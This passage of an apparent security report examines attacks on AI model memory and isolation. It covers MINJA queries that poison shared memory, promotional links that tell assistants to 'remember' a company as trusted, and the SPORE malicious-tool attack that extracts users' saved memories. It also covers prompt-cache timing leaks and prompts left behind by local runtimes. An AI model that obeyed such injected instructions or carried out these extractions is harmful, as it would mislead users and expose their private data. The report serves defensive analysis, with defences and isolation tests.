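| Six legitimate records | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

The tests with five and ten retrieved records used four attack queries instead of two, but using four made little difference when the product retrieved three records.

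The fall was largely due to the product ranking records in memory by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one question into another. A genuine question about the victim patient contains one patient number and an attack query contains two, so legitimate records matched a genuine question more closely and tended to take the three available places.

When the model retrieved more records, the attacker's were among them again. With six legitimate records and four malicious ones in memory, a search for ten could return all of them. Even then, the attack succeeded less often than with an empty memory, so the correct examples probably also helped after retrieval by giving the model a good pattern to follow.

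Injection success on GPT-4o-mini fell from 100% to 26.67% once memory held legitimate records. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues attribute the fall to the product selecting the malicious records less often, so their measure seems to depend partly on retrieval. The fall therefore doesn't mean that most of the malicious records were missing from memory, and the measure isn't directly comparable with the injection rates in the MINJA paper.

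They argue that the attack would be much harder in a real hospital, whose system could contain millions of records. The number of records may matter less than they suggest. Two of their six records concerned the victim patient. The harmless queries in the MINJA tests never mentioned the victim, and adding more of them made little difference in two of the three settings. Even a very large store might have no records about a newly admitted patient, and the attacker's records would then be the closest match. The re-examination also used at most four attack queries for its one pair of patients, while the original health and shopping tests used 15 per pair.

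Still, six records were enough to cut the attack's success rate from 62% to below 7% on the same model. *SMSR* (2026) also treats legitimate memories as diluting the attack, and claims a formal bound on the effect. A threat model in which an ordinary user can poison shared memory should therefore also specify the store's initial state. The most useful details are how many records already cover the attacker's chosen subject, how many the attacker can add, and how many the product retrieves. A store may be empty at launch or after an administrator clears it, so a test on a full store could understate the risk at those times.

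Developers also have to choose how many records an assistant retrieves. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that saving and retrieving memories aggressively helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities. Cutting retrieval from ten records to three might block some attacks but lose useful history.

Legitimate records protect a store only if they compete with the attacker's for a place in the context window. If the product includes every saved note, as it does with the explicit list in Trojan Hippo Bench, useful notes cannot keep a malicious one out.

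### Filters that trusted too little or too much

Dong and colleagues tried to detect MINJA by asking GPT-4o to flag suspicious queries. With instructions written for the health attack, it caught 131 of 135 malicious queries in the MIMIC-III data but none of 135 in the shopping test. With more general instructions, it caught 53 of the malicious shopping queries and 123 of the malicious MIMIC-III queries, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless MIMIC-III queries. Blocking that many legitimate questions would make the assistant almost useless to hospital staff.

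Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues instead gave each potential memory a trust score from 0 to 1. Before the model runs, their system checks the user's query for suspicious wording. Afterwards, it checks the generated code for dangerous operations and may ask a language model whether the code is relevant to the question. Only high-scoring records enter memory. Their scores decline with age, and the product ignores records whose scores fall below a threshold.

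In a test with 101 malicious queries, using GPT-4o-mini as both the assistant and its guard, 23 potential memories reached the scoring stage. The system rejected all of them, including harmless ones. This prevented the attacker from poisoning the memory, but it also left the memory empty and therefore useless to everyone else.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system accepted 82 of 151 potential memories, 54 of them malicious, and gave all 82 a perfect score of 1.0. Filtering at retrieval with the standard threshold of 0.5 would therefore have removed none of them. The researchers conclude that the defence was measuring the model's confidence, which persuasive wording can raise. They suggest checking claims against an outside source instead, such as a database that shows whether two patient records have been merged.

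The test was also easier for the defence than real use would be, because the scoring could check the assistant's answers against the correct ones in the dataset. A working hospital assistant would rarely have the correct answer in advance.

Lowering a record's trust score as it ages might not help much against an active attacker. Dong and colleagues point out that someone with an account can add poisoned records just before the victim asks a question. If every record's score falls at the same rate, older legitimate records would lose trust first, even though they may be what keeps the attacker's records out of the context window.

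### Links that arrive as the user's own words

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using links to write advertising into assistants' memories. The links were often behind website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which combines a request to summarize the page with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

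Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to remember.

The company has to publish a link, and the user has to click it while signed in to an assistant that accepts text from links and can save memories. The company doesn't need an account with the assistant or access to the user's device. This is a lower barrier than MINJA's, which requires an account on a system with shared memory and a series of queries. Free tools generate the buttons, so a website owner doesn't need to write the prompt.

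A product can in principle mark the text of a web page or an email as outside content, but text from a clicked link arrives where the user's own request normally goes. A rule that lets only the user's messages into memory, which worked fairly well in Trojan Hippo Bench, would probably let the link's instruction through. To block it, the product would have to record that the text came from a link.

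The motive is promotion. A company can put the same button on every page of its site and benefit even if only a few visitors' assistants save the instruction. Because the company is identifiable and has a reputation to protect, rules may deter it more than they would a criminal. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for search marketing, found it unclear whether AI platforms would punish the practice as a policy violation or leave it as a grey-area marketing tactic. In a separate article, Search Engine Journal criticised share buttons of this kind because the link includes no notice that it will write to the user's assistant's memory.

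Microsoft says its assistant, Copilot, filters known injection patterns, separates users' instructions from outside content, and lets users view and delete memories. In several cases, researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Security staff can search email and chat messages for links with wording typical of these attacks, and users can check where a button leads before they click. Microsoft advises people who have clicked a suspicious link to consider clearing their assistant's memory, though that would also delete useful notes.

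John Michael Thomas, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* (2026), proposed opening prompts from links in a mode that saves nothing by default. This would address the cause more directly than searching for suspicious words, which a company could always avoid by rewording its instruction. It would also inconvenience users little, because someone who clicks a button for a summary probably doesn't want to change their assistant permanently. The mode would have to block memory writes, not just hide the conversation from the history.

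### Fifty prompts and an unknown number of clicks

Microsoft counted 50 distinct prompts but did not report how many people received them, how many clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many later recommendations changed. Some prompts might have reached far more people than others. Microsoft says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

The closest thing to evidence of success is a demonstration with a fictional website. Clicking the site's button added it to the assistant's list of memories as a trusted source. This shows that the attack could work on one assistant at the time, but a single example cannot give a success rate. The company also benefits only if the saved note influences a later answer.

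How the links were collected also affects the count. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), Noam Kochavi, one of the researchers, explained that links which fill in a prompt are a legitimate feature and that many of those his team found were innocent. The team noticed the word "remember" in one of them and then used such keywords to separate the suspicious links from the rest. Microsoft's observation that every prompt contained a phrase like "remember" may therefore reflect the search as much as the companies' habits. The search could have missed prompts with other wording, as well as buttons that people clicked on websites without receiving the link by email, so fifty is best read as a minimum for the number of distinct attempts.

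Some later accounts treated these attempts as if they had succeeded. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies the harm as having occurred on the grounds that Microsoft had tracked actual attempts. Those attempts are good evidence of intent, but the assistants may have ignored the instructions. The entry's AI-generated summary also refers to more than 50 companies, although Microsoft found 31.

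### How field evidence changes an estimate of likelihood

The likelihood of harm depends both on how often people try an attack and on how often it works. If each click comes from a different user, a rough estimate for promotional links is:

Expected number of users affected = *n* × *s* × *u*

Here *n* is the number of clicks, *s* is the share of clicks after which the assistant saves the instruction, and *u* is the share of saved instructions that later change an answer.

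Microsoft's report is evidence about *n*. It shows that unrelated companies are already attempting the attack and that the tools for it are free. Giorgio Severi, who studies attacks on assistants' memory for Microsoft's AI red team, said on the podcast that he had expected attackers to take much longer to start using it. A team whose assistant accepts prompts from links should now assume that some of its users will click one of these buttons.

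The report gives no figure for *s* or *u*, and the estimate can depend heavily on both. Suppose 10,000 users of a product each click one promotional link in a year, and half of all saved instructions later affect an answer. If the assistant saves the instruction 1% of the time, about 50 users are affected. At 60%, about 3,000 are. The team can measure *s* on its own product by clicking test links and checking the saved memories.

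MINJA's 76.8% rate cannot show how often promotional links succeed, because it measures how well repeated queries corrupt worked examples in a shared store. The links try to add a preference to one user's memory with a single request. A high laboratory rate and a field report together strengthen the evidence that an attack is likely only if both concern the same path through the product.

The lack of a similar field report for MINJA is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it. Microsoft could look for links in email traffic, but a MINJA attacker types into an organisation's own assistant, and an outside security company may never see those records. A team whose assistant has shared memory could reasonably rate MINJA attempts as less likely than promotional links but still treat success as likely, especially when the memory store is new.

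### Whether a malicious user is a realistic attacker

Dong and colleagues present the ordinary user as a realistic attacker. Some earlier research on poisoned memory assumed that the attacker could edit the store directly, which normally requires an insider's privileges. An ordinary account is much easier to get, and the attacker can use it without breaking into anything.

Torres and colleagues disagree, calling MINJA's attacker "impractical" because interacting directly with someone's personal agent would require that person's credentials. Their own attackers send email. Evidence from *MemPoison* (2026) also supports paying more attention to outside content. Across ten agents without defences, poisoned memory moved between 55% and 67% of responses towards the attacker's target. Memories that came from tools or other agents caused more corruption than those from user input.

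The disagreement comes from different assumptions about who shares the memory. Torres and colleagues consider an assistant that belongs to one person, and they are right that another user cannot get into its memory without that person's account. Dong and colleagues consider a memory shared by many people, which an attacker can write to from their own account. Torres and colleagues also count employees and contractors as possible attackers. If an employer ran an assistant with one memory for all staff, such an attacker could type the false record into it instead of disguising it in an email.

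| Attacker | Separate memory for each user | Memory shared between users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Corrupts only their own answers | Can corrupt other users' answers |
| Company with a promotional link | Can affect each person who clicks | Can affect people who never clicked |
| Sender of a malicious email | Can affect the person whose assistant reads it | Can affect that person's colleagues |
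| Holder of a stolen account | Can affect the account's owner | Can affect others, but an ordinary account may be enough |

Memory can also be shared in ways the interface doesn't show. Severi warned that when several agents share a memory store, an attack on one could affect another, depending on the safeguards. A threat model should therefore state which accounts and agents read from each store, even if every user appears to have a private assistant.

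The fictional assistant keeps separate notes on each user, so a malicious user poses little threat to other people's memories as long as that separation works. A promotional link would be a greater concern if the makers let links fill in the text box, because it could lead the assistant to save an instruction to favour one supplier, which could then influence the emails it drafts. If the makers later added a shared memory for teams, any member could try to poison it. The risk would be greatest in the first weeks, when the store had few legitimate records to compete with the attacker's.

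## Separation between users of one hosted service

A hosted chat product keeps text from many users on the same servers. A claim that users are isolated from each other can be true of one storage layer and false of another. For example, a product might keep each user's saved memory separate while its server reuses computation from one user's prompt to answer another user's more quickly.

### Filters, separate stores and separate keys

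With logical separation, all users' records are in one physical store. Each record has an account identifier, and the product's code filters every query to return only the current user's records. With physical separation, each user or customer has a separate store, so a query missing the filter can't reach anyone else's records unless the code also opens the wrong store.

Encrypting each user's records with a separate key can protect records that share a store. If the product decrypts each record with the current user's key, another user's record fetched by mistake stays unreadable. This doesn't help if the code picks the wrong key, and it doesn't protect text the product has already decrypted for the model.

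*Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen et al., 2026) describes isolation in three production systems, citing the providers' own pages. ChatGPT and Claude tie each saved memory to an account, and ChatGPT's business workspaces add a boundary around the organisation. Mem0, the memory package used in Trojan Hippo Bench, keeps all memories in the same databases and separates them with filters for the user, agent, session and application. For ChatGPT and Claude, the paper describes what users should be able to reach, which a provider could enforce with filters, separate stores or separate keys.

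A filter protects users' data only if every route to the data applies it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports tests of a memory service that divides a customer's agents into groups. About 44% of searches from the wrong group returned the test record. Fetching the record by its identifier worked every time, because that part of the code checked the customer but not the group. After a repair in May 2026, the service refused all 36 requests from agents without enough permission and allowed all 36 from agents that had it. The leak was between groups within one customer, but a product that checked only a user's organisation would expose colleagues' data to each other in the same way.

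*Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports that a system called AgentMemory failed a test of separation between users. According to a later issue report, a shared search function had left out the filter for agents.

Access controls can also fail when a record is stored without an owner. In the system described in *Entity-Collision* (2026), a background process used a language model to turn conversations into short facts, but saved them without an owner's name. The system treated such records as belonging to itself, so a fact about one user's meeting could bypass the access controls on the conversation it came from. The developers found the fault before it exposed any outside user's data, and fixed it with one line of code that copies the owner from the source.

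*Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) treats an entry as private if its sharing label is missing or malformed, which is the safer choice. The system enforces this in code, whatever the prompt contains. However, its visibility formula determines which agents can read an entry and includes no condition on users, so one must be added to keep users separate.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments called MemLeak, in which a search of pooled memories returned another user's entries. Dividing the store, filtering by owner, or checking the owner of the returned text could each block the leak. A product that both filters and checks still has some protection if a developer forgets the filter.

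### A reply that reached the wrong user

In March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to a bug in an open-source library that connected OpenAI's servers to a cache of user information.

The servers reached the cache through a pool of reusable connections. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply stayed on the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. Usually the mismatch caused an error, but sometimes the leftover data looked valid because it was of the expected type. A change OpenAI made at 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March sharply increased the number of cancelled requests.

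The fault may also have shown users the first message of someone else's new conversation. It may have exposed the names, email and payment addresses, and partial card details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI believed the number of people whose data actually reached someone else was extremely low.

This storage fault exposed users' data without an attacker or prompt injection. Filtering requests would not have prevented it, because a server could request the right user's data and receive a reply meant for another user. OpenAI fixed the library and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. Encrypting each user's cached data with a separate key might also have helped.

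### A malicious tool used by the right account

Ownership checks don't stop an assistant from sending a user's own memories to an outsider. Gao and colleagues study this risk in assistants that use third-party tools, such as a weather service.

In this threat model, the attacker develops a tool that people connect to their assistants. The attacker can change the tool's responses after people have connected it, and can test attacks on the assistant using an ordinary account. The attacker cannot read the victim's memory store or prompts, and does not know the model's weights. The attacker has nearly the same access as an outside author, but also receives whatever the assistant sends to the tool.

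The attack requires a product that automatically retrieves memories related to the current text, including text from a tool. The user makes an ordinary request, and the assistant calls the tool. The tool's response then leads the assistant to call it again with private text from the context window. The account filter allows every retrieval because the memories belong to the current user.

Persistence helps the attacker in two ways. First, in the SPORE attack, the malicious instruction stays in the conversation from the first response, so later responses can be written mainly to steer the memory search. If every response repeated the instruction, its wording would distort the search and keep bringing back the same records. Second, agent frameworks typically limit an assistant to between five and 20 tool calls per request, so SPORE leaves text in the conversation or in saved memory that restarts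 the extraction during later requests.

The researchers filled a test memory with 200 records, from medical conversations in one set of tests and personal conversations in another. The table shows the share of records that the attacker obtained from an assistant running on GPT-5-mini.

| How the victim used the assistant | Medical | Personal |
|---|---|---|
| 200 requests that called the tool | 80.0% | 57.5% |
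| One request that called the tool, then others in the same session | 14.0% | 5.0% |
| Five such requests, each in a new session with others after it | 25.0% | 22.0% |
| Twenty such requests, each in a new session with others after it | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| One request that called the tool, then 200 everyday questions in new sessions | 76.5% | 69.0% |

When the attacker's text entered saved memory, a single use of the tool yielded almost as many medical records as 200 uses, and a larger number of personal records. But the 200 later questions were on the same subject as that text, so the product was likely to retrieve it. When the questions were less similar to the text, the rate for medical records fell to 42.0%.

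The attack was also easier to notice than one might expect from these rates, because the assistant properly answered only 61.5% of the user's requests in the first medical test. A user might therefore have stopped using the tool. A memory design that summarised records and controlled when to retrieve them reduced extraction in the same kind of test to 55.0% of medical records and 26.5% of personal ones.

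Gao and colleagues then tried SPORE on Dify and Coze, two platforms for building assistants, with Mem0 as the memory. They used their own installations and public data, and obtained 29.5% to 67.5% of the records. They did not attack the memory features of ChatGPT or Claude, so readers can't apply these rates to those products.

Removing saved memory would not eliminate this attack route. *ContextLeak* (2026) studies malicious tools that obtain the user's prompt, the conversation history or the list of available tools. Tools prepared using one model also worked well against assistants running on other models.

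Gao and colleagues tested two defences in the setting where SPORE had extracted 80.0% of the records. Having a language model check tool responses for injected instructions reduced the extraction rate to 54.0%. Adding a system prompt rule against sending private data reduced it to 32.5%.

They recommend, but did not test, extending isolation to tools, so that the platform classifies memories by sensitivity and gives each tool only the kinds it needs. A weather service could then receive a place and a date but no medical history. This should work well for tools with narrow needs, but a medical booking service would still receive some health information, and a classification error could still expose the wrong record. The attack's main precondition is third-party tools, which the fictional assistant does not have unless its makers add them.

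### Timing differences in a shared cache

A prompt cache shared between users can reveal information about one user's text to another through response times alone. To process a prompt, the server calculates intermediate values for each token. With prompt caching, it keeps these values and reuses them when a later prompt starts with the same text, so the reply begins sooner. An attacker can guess the start of another user's prompt, send it and time the response. A fast response suggests that somebody recently sent the same text.

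Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 to see whether they shared cached prompts between accounts. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The researchers compared 250 response times for such prompts with 250 for prompts of new random letters.

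If the accounts share no cache, the two sets of times should follow the same distribution. The researchers measured the largest gap between them in the direction that caching would produce:

*D* = max over *t* of [*F*₁(*t*) − *F*₂(*t*)]

Here *F*₁(*t*) is the share of matching prompts that received a response by time *t*, and *F*₂(*t*) is the share for new prompts. They reported a cache only if a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests, and they used a stricter threshold when they ran several tests.

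They detected caching at eight providers, and seven of these shared a cache between all users of at least one model.

| Who shared the cache | Where Gu and colleagues found it | What an observer might infer |
|---|---|---|
| All users | Seven providers, including OpenAI's embedding model | Someone, perhaps at another company, recently sent a prompt with this beginning |
| Members of one organisation | Chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic | A colleague recently sent such a prompt |
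| Nobody else | DeepSeek | Nothing about other users |

An embedding model turns text into numbers for purposes such as search, so a cache shared between its users could reveal something about the documents in a retrieval index. The timing test failed to detect DeepSeek's cache, which was identified from token counts in its responses instead. Finding no timing difference at another provider therefore doesn't prove that it had no cache.

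An observer could learn only limited information. Gu and colleagues could not extract an unknown prompt token by token, because one wrong guess ends the match and each guess puts the attacker's own text into the cache. Detection was also no better than chance when the prompt or the matching part was very short. A standard form with a few personal details might be easier to attack, because most of its text is known. If the fictional assistant places a user's saved notes before the conversation, an observer might have to guess those notes first.

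Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the affected providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper came out. They did not count cache sharing within an organisation as a vulnerability at OpenAI or Anthropic, because both companies documented it. A company that knows this can put groups of employees with different access into separate organisations.

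Attacks on the software that runs models have since become stronger. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes PromptPeek, which recovers full prompts from the cache of SGLang, an open-source program for running models. *Mirage* (2026) assumes an attacker can time the whole streamed reply, not just its first token. But results from a controlled server may not hold on a busy one. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) examines how competition for a shared server can make the timing signal unreliable. The 2024 audit doesn't show which commercial services are still exposed, because several have changed since then.

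Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user and expect most of the speed benefit to remain, since different people rarely send long prompts with the same beginning. *Mirage* treats the lost sharing as a real drawback. Both views can be right, because in a chat product every prompt may begin with the same long system prompt. The product could share the cached system prompt and keep everything after it private. SafeKV, a system described in *Mirage*, instead tries to detect sensitive text and restricts its reuse, so its protection depends on the detector's accuracy.

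A threat model can include malicious users and still miss leaks through a shared prompt cache. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who tries to reach other users' memory in an autonomous assistant. But it assumes that the infrastructure running the model is trustworthy, and it excludes hardware side channels, which reveal information through effects such as timing. A shared prompt cache is part of that infrastructure, so the analysis would not cover an attacker who learns information from the cache's response times.

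### Harm between users who share memory on purpose

When a product deliberately shares memory within a team, one person's harmless request can spoil another's answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *No Attacker Needed*, and Jiang and colleagues cite the problem in the PerMIT paper as a way for shared memory to cause harm without an adversary.

In one example, a user asks a health-record assistant to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The assistant saves the exchange. When a colleague asks the same question and means the calendar year, the assistant silently applies the first user's definition and gives the wrong number.

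Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such conventions, covering definitions, ways of processing data and working procedures. They chose tasks that GPT-4o completed correctly without the convention in shared memory, then reran them with it present. They also tested a defence in which a language model removes personal conventions before the product saves an exchange.

| What users shared | Answers affected without the defence | Answers affected with it |
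|---|---|---|
| Memory of past health-record queries (MIMIC-III data) | 59.6% | 41% |
| Memory of past health-record queries (eICU data) | 70.7% | 33% |
| Conversation history in a simulated Slack workspace | 57.4% | 6% |

These rates measure how often a convention caused harm when it conflicted with a related task. They don't show how often colleagues' requests conflict in practice, because the researchers designed the conventions to cause errors.

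The defence worked best on ordinary conversation. The health assistant also saved program code as an example for later answers, and this code could still apply a convention after the written description of it was gone. Users might not notice the result, since without the defence, 98% of the failures on the eICU data were wrong answers and only 2% were visible failures to answer.

Approval by other users may not solve this. In PerMIT's design for shared memory, people can use an entry without confirming it once enough others have approved it. A convention that suits everyone who approved it could still be wrong for the next person. Yang and colleagues suggest recording the user, task and scope of each entry, and checking that it still applies before giving it to someone else.

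### Isolation statements and tests with two accounts

A threat model should define isolation at each layer in terms that someone can test. The tests below use two accounts, A and B, which the tester controls. Account A enters an invented phrase that should not appear anywhere else.

| Layer | Statement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Only the owner can find, open or continue a conversation, unless the owner shares it | B searches for A's phrase, then requests A's conversation by its identifier |
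| Saved memory | Every note keeps its owner, including notes that the product derives later | A saves an invented fact; after any background processing, B asks about it and requests the note by its identifier |
| Retrieval index | The product searches only files the current user may read and checks ownership again before using a passage | A uploads a file containing the phrase; B asks a question that closely matches it |
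| Cache | Cached data reaches only its owner, and the document names who shares each prompt cache | B opens pages that A has just loaded; B also times prompts that begin like A's against new ones |
| Log | Only named staff roles can read logs, and a customer's administrators see only their own organisation's entries | With A and B in different organisations, B's administrator searches and exports logs for A's phrase |

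The tester should run the tests twice, once with both accounts in the same organisation and once with them in different organisations, because the statements may allow more sharing within an organisation.

Each test also needs a check that it can detect a leak. If B can't retrieve A's invented fact, the tester should confirm that A still can. In the memory service with the faulty group filter, about one search in seven missed the record even from the right group, so an empty result could reflect a poor search. For the timing test, the tester should first confirm that A gets a faster response when repeating its own prompt.

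Some tests need many repetitions. If a faulty search exposes a record 44% of the time and the attempts are independent, three attempts would miss the leak about 18% of the time. Gu and colleagues' most demanding timing tests cost up to $8.44 each at the prices of the chat models they audited, so a deployer could afford to repeat them after changing providers. A permission check usually returns the same result every time, so trying every route is more useful than repeating one.

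When B requests A's note, the service should give the same response as for a note that doesn't exist, or B could learn that the note is there. *memorywire* (2026), a vendor-neutral format for operations on agents' memory, includes a threat entry for someone who knows the identifier of another agent's record. Its software checks both the identifier and the owner before changing a record, and gives the same error whichever check fails. All human operators share one credential and so are not isolated from each other, which the entry lists as a residual risk.

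If A and B share a team memory, the tester can adapt Yang and colleagues' method by asking B's question before and after A has an ordinary conversation on the same subject. A malicious tool sends the text to its developer, so looking for A's phrase in B's account would not detect it. The tester would have to run a harmless tool and inspect what it receives from A.

Testing with two accounts on a quiet system would probably not have revealed the March 2023 fault either, because it appeared when servers cancelled many requests. The tester would need to load a test copy of the product heavily and cancel account A's requests while account B opens its own history. Staff would also have to check the internal logs, which neither account can read.

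## Prompts left behind on a user's own machine

Some people try to avoid the risks of a shared service by downloading a language model with public weights and running it on their own computer. Olejnik, a privacy researcher, calls this a safer alternative because the user's data never leaves the device. LM Studio (2026), which makes a desktop app for running local models, promises in its privacy policy that the app saves everything on the user's device and never transmits conversations with the models. The text is therefore still on the machine after the conversation ends.

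Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, argue that running a model locally determines only where the computation happens, not what data the assistant gathers, how long the data stays, or who can read it. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, measured some of these effects on Linux. They tested llama.cpp, an open-source engine for running models, and its bundled server, llama-server, as well as LM Studio and Ollama, two popular applications that use llama.cpp internally.

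### Four boundaries and three attackers

Ibrahim and colleagues divide the software into four boundaries, each with its own security goal and attacker.

| Boundary | Goal | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The program safely rejects malformed model files | A malicious model provider, who supplies the file |
| Lifetime | As little prompt text as possible stays readable in memory after the reply | An unprivileged process under the user's account |
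| Persistence | The application doesn't leave prompts on disk unintentionally | An unprivileged process under the user's account |
| Isolation | One client of the server can't obtain another's prompts or conversations | A client with a valid key but no access to the machine's files or memory |

For the last three boundaries, the team put a new random identifier in each prompt and later searched for it in memory, on disk or in another client's session. A match showed which prompt the text came from.

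The threat model excludes an attacker who already controls the operating system. Such an attacker can read a prompt while the model is processing it, so every program would fail the tests, however carefully it deleted the text afterwards. Excluding this attacker lets the tests measure what the software exposes to someone with ordinary access. Chung and Badhe also exclude this attacker and note that a malicious operating-system provider could forge the evidence an auditor relies on. They want auditors to state which attacker each audit assumes, such as another user of the computer, a repair technician or malware without administrator rights. A product that does well against one of these may still fail against a stronger attacker.

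### A clean result for model files

To test the integrity boundary, Ibrahim and colleagues gave llama.cpp malformed model files. They also ran a fuzzer, a program that feeds software altered inputs to try to make it fail, for 24 hours and more than 12 million attempts. The parser, the code that reads model files, rejected every malformed file and never crashed.

Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, report ten vulnerabilities from an audit of llama.cpp that covered model-file metadata, the server and an Android integration. Five were still unpatched on 1 June 2026. The oss-security mailing list's *Security Advisory* (2026) describes several flaws of medium to critical severity in the model-file parsers.

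The results may differ because the researchers tested different versions, or because the fuzzer missed the faulty code. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that flaws may exist outside the cases they explored, so their clean result is weak evidence that a model file from a stranger is safe to open. *LIMA* (Sen, Longoria and Liu, 2026) treats untrusted model files as a distinct attack surface because local programs often load files shared by members of the public.

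### Copies that stay in memory

A server copies a prompt several times while it reads the request, puts the text into the model's chat format and prepares the input. It then releases the memory, usually without overwriting it, so the text can stay there until the program reuses the space. Ibrahim and colleagues found 13 or 14 readable copies of each prompt after the server had replied.

In a longer test, 12 clients used the same server process in turn. The researchers then repeated the test with a patch that cleared selected parts of memory, including the KV cache, which stores intermediate values for each token.

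| Measure | Original program | Patched program |
|---|---|---|
| Clients whose prompts were recoverable | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Readable copies | 110 | 78 |
| Recovered data | 10.8 MB | 3.35 MB |

The patch reduced the amount of recovered data by 69% but did not fully protect any additional client, because one surviving copy is enough to reveal a prompt. The amount of data is also only a rough measure of exposure, since it appears to include whole memory regions that contained a match, not just the prompt text.

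Clearing the KV cache changed the average response time by less than 0.6%. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the hard part is finding every copy, since erasing known copies adds little delay. A complete fix could still slow responses more, because this test timed only the clearing of the KV cache.

Moving part of the computation to a graphics processor still left prompts recoverable from ordinary memory, because the server prepared them there. The researchers could recover nine identifiers after one request, and the same nine remained after ten idle seconds. After the server closed, they found none in the memory regions they examined. Closing the server therefore seems a useful precaution, though the test did not establish whether the computer had overwritten the physical memory.

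These results show that the text remains in memory, but not that every program on the machine can read it. Ibrahim and colleagues give browser extensions as one example of a local attacker, but an extension normally can't read another program's memory. Some operating systems also restrict ordinary programs from reading each other's memory, even when they run under the same account.

### Logs, histories and copied documents

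Prompts lasted much longer under LM Studio's default settings. The tested version wrote them to a plain-text log, where the researchers could still find them days later. When they turned off logging of sensitive data and restarted the application, the same search found nothing. They also found no prompts in the Ollama files they examined.

*Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) examined older versions of the programs, from August 2025, on Windows and Linux. Murtuza entered ten prompts in each program, shut down the computer normally and searched the disk.

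| Program | What he recovered |
|---|---|
| LM Studio | All ten prompts and replies, with timestamps |
| Ollama | All ten prompts typed at the command line, but not the replies |
| llama.cpp | Prompts included in the command that started the program, but none typed in interactive mode |

Ollama's command-line history did not include prompts that other software sent through its API. Ibrahim and colleagues' clean result would be compatible with Murtuza's if they used the API, but it shouldn't reassure someone who types prompts at the command line.

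Turning off LM Studio's log doesn't necessarily remove the conversation history, which the application keeps so that users can return to old chats. Murtuza also found that LM Studio can keep text extracted from documents after the user has deleted the originals. Files attached to a chat may remain after the user deletes the chat. Someone who wants to erase a conversation has to check the log, the history and any copies of documents separately.

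Tests gave more support to the claim that prompts stay on the device. Ibrahim and colleagues monitored 205 Ollama sessions and saw no attempts to connect to an outside server. A similar test of LM Studio found no outgoing prompts. However, LM Studio now sells optional cloud models and web search, which send data off the device. According to its policy, LM Studio doesn't store this data after completing the request, but a user who wants a conversation to stay local has to avoid those features.

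### A local server with several clients

A family or small office might share a model on one powerful computer. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether llama-server keeps such users' conversations separate. They gave two clients different valid keys and turned on an optional feature for saving conversations. One client could restore the other's saved conversation in all 200 trials. The server checked that the key was valid, but not that the conversation belonged to that client.

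The researchers then asked each model to continue the restored conversation. The models repeated the first client's secret in 126 of 200 trials: all 50 with Gemma, all 50 with Qwen, 25 of 50 with Nemotron and one of 50 with Phi-4. The second client had already gained access to the saved state, so Phi-4's low rate doesn't mean it protected the conversation.

The server's shared prompt cache created a separate leak through response times, like the one Gu and colleagues found in hosted services. Ibrahim and colleagues measured how well these times separated cached prompts from new ones with the area under the curve (AUC), which here means:

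AUC = *P*(*T*ₙ > *T*꜀)

*T*ₙ is the time to the first token for a randomly chosen new prompt, and *T*꜀ is the time to the first token for a randomly chosen cached one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every new prompt took longer than every cached one.

The AUC was 1.000 for all four models, both on the same machine and over a real internet connection. With Nemotron, the average time was 20 milliseconds for cached prompts and 786 for new ones. In simulations, the AUC remained 1.000 when random network delays had a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, and ranged from 0.85 to almost 1 at 500 milliseconds. The researchers kept unrelated work off their main test machine, so the difference might be even harder to detect on a heavily used server.

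Both attacks require a server that someone else can reach. LM Studio has separate settings for opening its server to the local network and for requiring an access token, so exposure depends partly on the user's choices. In July 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 Ollama servers and 1,221 llama.cpp servers that were reachable from the public internet. The count does not measure how many of those servers had several users or saved conversations.

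### Who is responsible for a fix

Ibrahim and colleagues disclosed the flaws to the affected maintainers but report no replies. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* is the best available guide to its developers' position. It makes operators responsible for keeping tenants apart and doesn't count failures in this area as vulnerabilities. It also advises against exposing llama-server to untrusted networks. In January 2026, the project accepted ngxson's *security* (2026), which narrowed its definition of a vulnerability.

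The policy is understandable for volunteers who can't control how others deploy their software. But an office that gives each employee a different key could easily assume that the keys keep employees' conversations separate. The policy's section on tenants discusses several models sharing memory, so it doesn't clearly cover two clients of one model.

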